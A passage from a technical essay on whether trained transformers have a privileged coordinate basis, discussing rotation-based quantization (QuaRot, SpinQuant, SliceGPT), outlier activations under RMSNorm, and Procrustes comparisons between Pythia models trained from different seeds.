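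Maes and colleagues found that mixing the weights that leave the same neuron slowed training. Rotating a block's output mixes the weights of W_out in this way, but they mixed every matrix, including those that feed the hidden units, so the slowdown may come from those matrices. They also found that Adam trained faster than in the standard coordinates when they rotated each gradient matrix using its singular vectors, recomputed every 200 steps. So the standard coordinates aren't the best ones for Adam, even where the choice of coordinates affects training.

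### What a change in rounding error shows

Compression experiments are also relevant to these claims, but the fact that a rotated model gives the same output is not evidence about training. SliceGPT's theorem holds for any weights, and Gong and colleagues confirmed it on a model that had never been trained.

In the real activation matrix that Jokar measured, a Hadamard rotation cut the crest factor from 28 to 5, which reduces rounding error. This suggests that the model's vectors have a special relation to the axes, because otherwise a random rotation would leave the rounding error unchanged on average. An untrained model would show no such drop, because its random weight matrices already make the entries of the stream roughly Gaussian.

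An increase in rounding error after rotation is also evidence of alignment. Full rotations often hurt in MXFP4 because the original coordinates confine extreme values to a few blocks. A random orthogonal rotation also makes tokens with massive activations harder to round, even though these tokens are the most strongly aligned. The benefit of rotation depends on the rounding scheme, so it isn't a good measure of how aligned a model is.

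The advantage of trained rotations over random ones is also weak evidence that the standard coordinates are special. If one direction carries most of the signal, training can rotate it to have equal entries in every coordinate, which makes most tokens easy to round. This works wherever the direction originally pointed, so SpinQuant's trained rotations could beat random ones even on a model with no basis alignment.

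### What rotation removes and what it preserves

Rotation changes the entries of a vector and everything computed from them one at a time, such as the largest entry, the crest factor, the kurtosis and the number of outlier coordinates. It preserves:

- the length of every token's vector
- the angles and dot products between vectors
- the eigenvalues of the signal's covariance or second-moment matrix
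- the dominant directions, which turn along with everything else.

The last two follow from one line of algebra. If C is the second-moment matrix and v is an eigenvector with Cv = λv, the rotated signal has the matrix QᵀCQ, and

QᵀCQ(Qᵀv) = QᵀCv = λQᵀv

The eigenvalue λ is the same, and the direction v has become Qᵀv.

QuaRot removes outlier coordinates, but the large component that produced them is still in the vector. Ashkboos and colleagues write that the method completely eliminates outlier features, which is true only of the coordinates. Taken alone, the largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B, 2,622, would become 4,096 entries of magnitude about 41 under a Hadamard rotation, without changing the vector's length.

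Its length matters because, under RMSNorm, one large entry makes all the others smaller. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned (7, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), whereas it would leave (1, 1) unchanged. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates in this way. They also found that the norm's gains for outlier coordinates are tiny, for instance 0.006 when the average is about 1. The outlier itself therefore contributes little to the next block, and its main effect is to scale down the other coordinates.

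They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens:

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Norms replaced by a function of each entry alone | 73 | 2.216 |
| Stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Stream clipped at 100 or 10 | – | training diverged |

Clipping and rotation both remove extreme entries, but clipping also shortens the vector, which changes how normalization rescales all the other coordinates. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so the rescaling is unaffected. This helps explain why a model can keep working after a rotation that removes every outlier coordinate but not after the deletion of a few large values.

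Training may therefore need some way to rescale the stream, but it doesn't need a large coordinate to do this. Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after each norm to rescale the stream directly. In models that also had gates in their attention blocks, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951.

### Concentrating the signal and spreading it

SliceGPT and QuaRot use the same freedom for opposite purposes. SliceGPT concentrates the signal in as few coordinates as possible so that it can delete the rest, while QuaRot spreads it as evenly as possible. The two tokens from the SliceGPT example, (1, 1) and (1.24, 0.68), show the difference:

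| | Original | Concentrated | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Second token | (1.24, 0.68) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1.13, 0.85) |
| Share of squared length in each coordinate | 63%, 37% | 98%, 2% | 50%, 50% |
| Largest entry | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| Length of each token | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Dot product of the tokens | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Eigenvalues | 3.92, 0.08 | 3.92, 0.08 | 3.92, 0.08 |

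The middle column is SliceGPT's choice, and a further 45-degree rotation gives the last one. Only the first four rows change.

SliceGPT's success depends on the eigenvalues, so it is no evidence of basis alignment. Suppose someone had secretly rotated the model by P before SliceGPT processed it. The second-moment matrix would be PᵀCP instead of C, and its eigenvectors would be the columns of PᵀQ instead of Q. SliceGPT would then turn the signal xP into

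xP · PᵀQ = xQ

which is what it would have produced from the original model. (The signs of the coordinates may differ, which doesn't matter.) It would delete the same directions and end up with the same perplexity. The baseline that prunes by weight norm without rotating does depend on the coordinates, but its failure has other possible explanations.

If the secret rotation P were random, the model's outlier coordinates would already be gone, and rotating the stream again with QuaRot would bring little or no further benefit. QuaRot's gains therefore depend on how the trained model's vectors line up with the axes.

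### The hidden units are different

This reasoning about the residual stream does not explain the gap between SpinQuant's two versions. For Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights and activations and a 16-bit cache, Liu and colleagues found that adding the online rotations to the fused ones raised average accuracy from 61.0% to 71.0% and lowered perplexity from 7.3 to 3.8. As with Llama 3 8B, the improvement comes from rotating the hidden vector of the feed-forward block.

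Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the MLP's hidden activations, and these can't be rotated before the nonlinearity without changing what the model computes. Their coordinates therefore do have a special role in how the model functions. That role comes from the architecture and would exist without any training.

The architecture also produces heavy tails by itself. Each hidden entry is the product of a gate and another number, h. Suppose the gate is max(g, 0), as with a ReLU, and g and h are independent standard Gaussians. The average square of the product is ½ · 1 = 0.5, and the average fourth power is 1.5 · 3 = 4.5. Kurtosis is then 4.5 / 0.5² = 18, even though both inputs are Gaussian. Rotating just before W_down would therefore make such a vector easier to round even in an untrained model. So a drop in rounding error from rotating the hidden units, unlike one from rotating the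 stream, is not evidence that training created the alignment.

Results from Park and colleagues' model support this. The model has almost no excess kurtosis, but an online Hadamard transform in its feed-forward blocks still lowered perplexity at W4A4KV4 from 19.6 to 13.5.

### The claim that trained models can't be rotated

Posts on the forum LessWrong in 2026 denied that one can rotate a trained model. In one, Guda writes that rotating the residual stream and the weights together should in principle preserve the model's function, but "that's not the way trained models work". Guda cites Anthropic's work on privileged bases in support.

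Elhage and colleagues found that a trained model's values look different along the standard axes than along random ones. This difference does not mean that the model needs the standard axes to work. When they rotated a trained model, its loss barely changed, and QuaRot and SpinQuant rely on the same fact in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

LayerNorm does tie a transformer to its basis to some extent, because, as *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out, its gains and mean subtraction don't commute with an arbitrary rotation. But folding the gains into the adjacent weights and converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm before rotating solves this exactly, so the model only has to be prepared correctly.

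Rotating the activations without adjusting the weights does change what a model does. Guda applied a fixed random rotation within a few high-variance directions of the stream, about 70% of the way through the network, and left the weights as they were. This changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts.

The mistake doesn't undermine Guda's main results, which concern directions rather than coordinates. For example, Guda finds that the predicted token's direction in the output matrix lies 84° to 87° from the main axes of variation in the stream. This angle stays the same if the stream and the weights rotate together.

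### Are independently trained models rotated copies of each other?

If coordinates are arbitrary, two models trained from different random seeds should end up with unrelated ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that they do. The paper studies nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 stream coordinates, that differ only in their training seed. McCann made 56 comparisons, matching eight of the models against the ninth at seven places in the network. For each comparison, McCann ran the same text through both models, subtracted the average activation, and solved the Procrustes problem to find the rotation R that best maps one model's activations to the other's.

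These rotations look random. If R is a random rotation, its distance from the identity (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries) should be close to √(2 · 512) = 32. The average distance was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R were also spread around the unit circle in the complex plane as they would be for random rotations.

At first sight this seems to conflict with outlier coordinates. If every direction in one model corresponds to a random direction in the other, why would both have extreme values along the axes? But neither test could detect a correspondence between outlier coordinates. The squared distance from the identity is

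2d − 2 tr(R)

so it depends only on the sum of R's diagonal entries. Suppose the second model were an exact copy of the first with its coordinates shuffled. Its outliers would be just as extreme, but in other positions. On average only one coordinate would stay in place, which gives a distance of about √(1,024 − 2) = 31.97. The eigenvalues of a shuffle are also spread almost evenly around the circle.

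McCann's comparison with shuffles is more useful. The closest shuffle of the coordinates was still 29.6 from R, about the distance expected for a random rotation, so the models don't differ mainly by a shuffle. But this distance is a poor test of whether a handful of coordinates match. If one outlier coordinate in the first model matched one in the second exactly, the distance would fall by only about 0.03, which is as much as McCann's comparisons vary anyway. Five matching pairs would lower it by about 0.15, or half a percent.

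Subtracting the average activation makes such a match even harder to see, because an outlier coordinate with nearly the same value for every token then contributes little to the fit. Both models could therefore have outlier coordinates even though the rotations look random. McCann's main text doesn't measure kurtosis or outliers. A direct check would be to find each model's outlier coordinates and look at the entries of R that connect them. Entries near 1 or −1 would mean the outliers correspond, while entries of about 0.04 would be typical of a random rotation.

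McCann goes further and argues that independently trained models compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. The evidence for this is weaker. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model mostly failed on the others, often doing worse than a constant guess. After rotation, it reconstructed 85% to 99% of the variance.

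But good reconstruction doesn't require matching features. In McCann's other experiment, on a two-layer model trained on strings of brackets, an autoencoder also reconstructed 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A stricter test is to compare when each feature is active in the two models. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is still far from a perfect match.

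Two models related by computational invariance would also need the same rotation at every layer, but McCann fits a new rotation at each place in the network. Oskin's results suggest that one rotation would not be enough. After Oskin aligned two ordinary models by their output directions, their concept directions in earlier layers were still about 90° apart, as unrelated directions would be.

The coordinates are more stable within a single training run than between seeds. McCann compared one Pythia model after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps and found a distance of 16.81 between R and the identity at a middle layer. By the formula above, the diagonal entries of R average 0.72, compared with about 0 between seeds. Much of the coordinate system is therefore in place by step 3,000, though it drifts afterward. This result covers only one model at one layer, but it fits the view that the coordinates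 depend more on the seed and early training than on the task.
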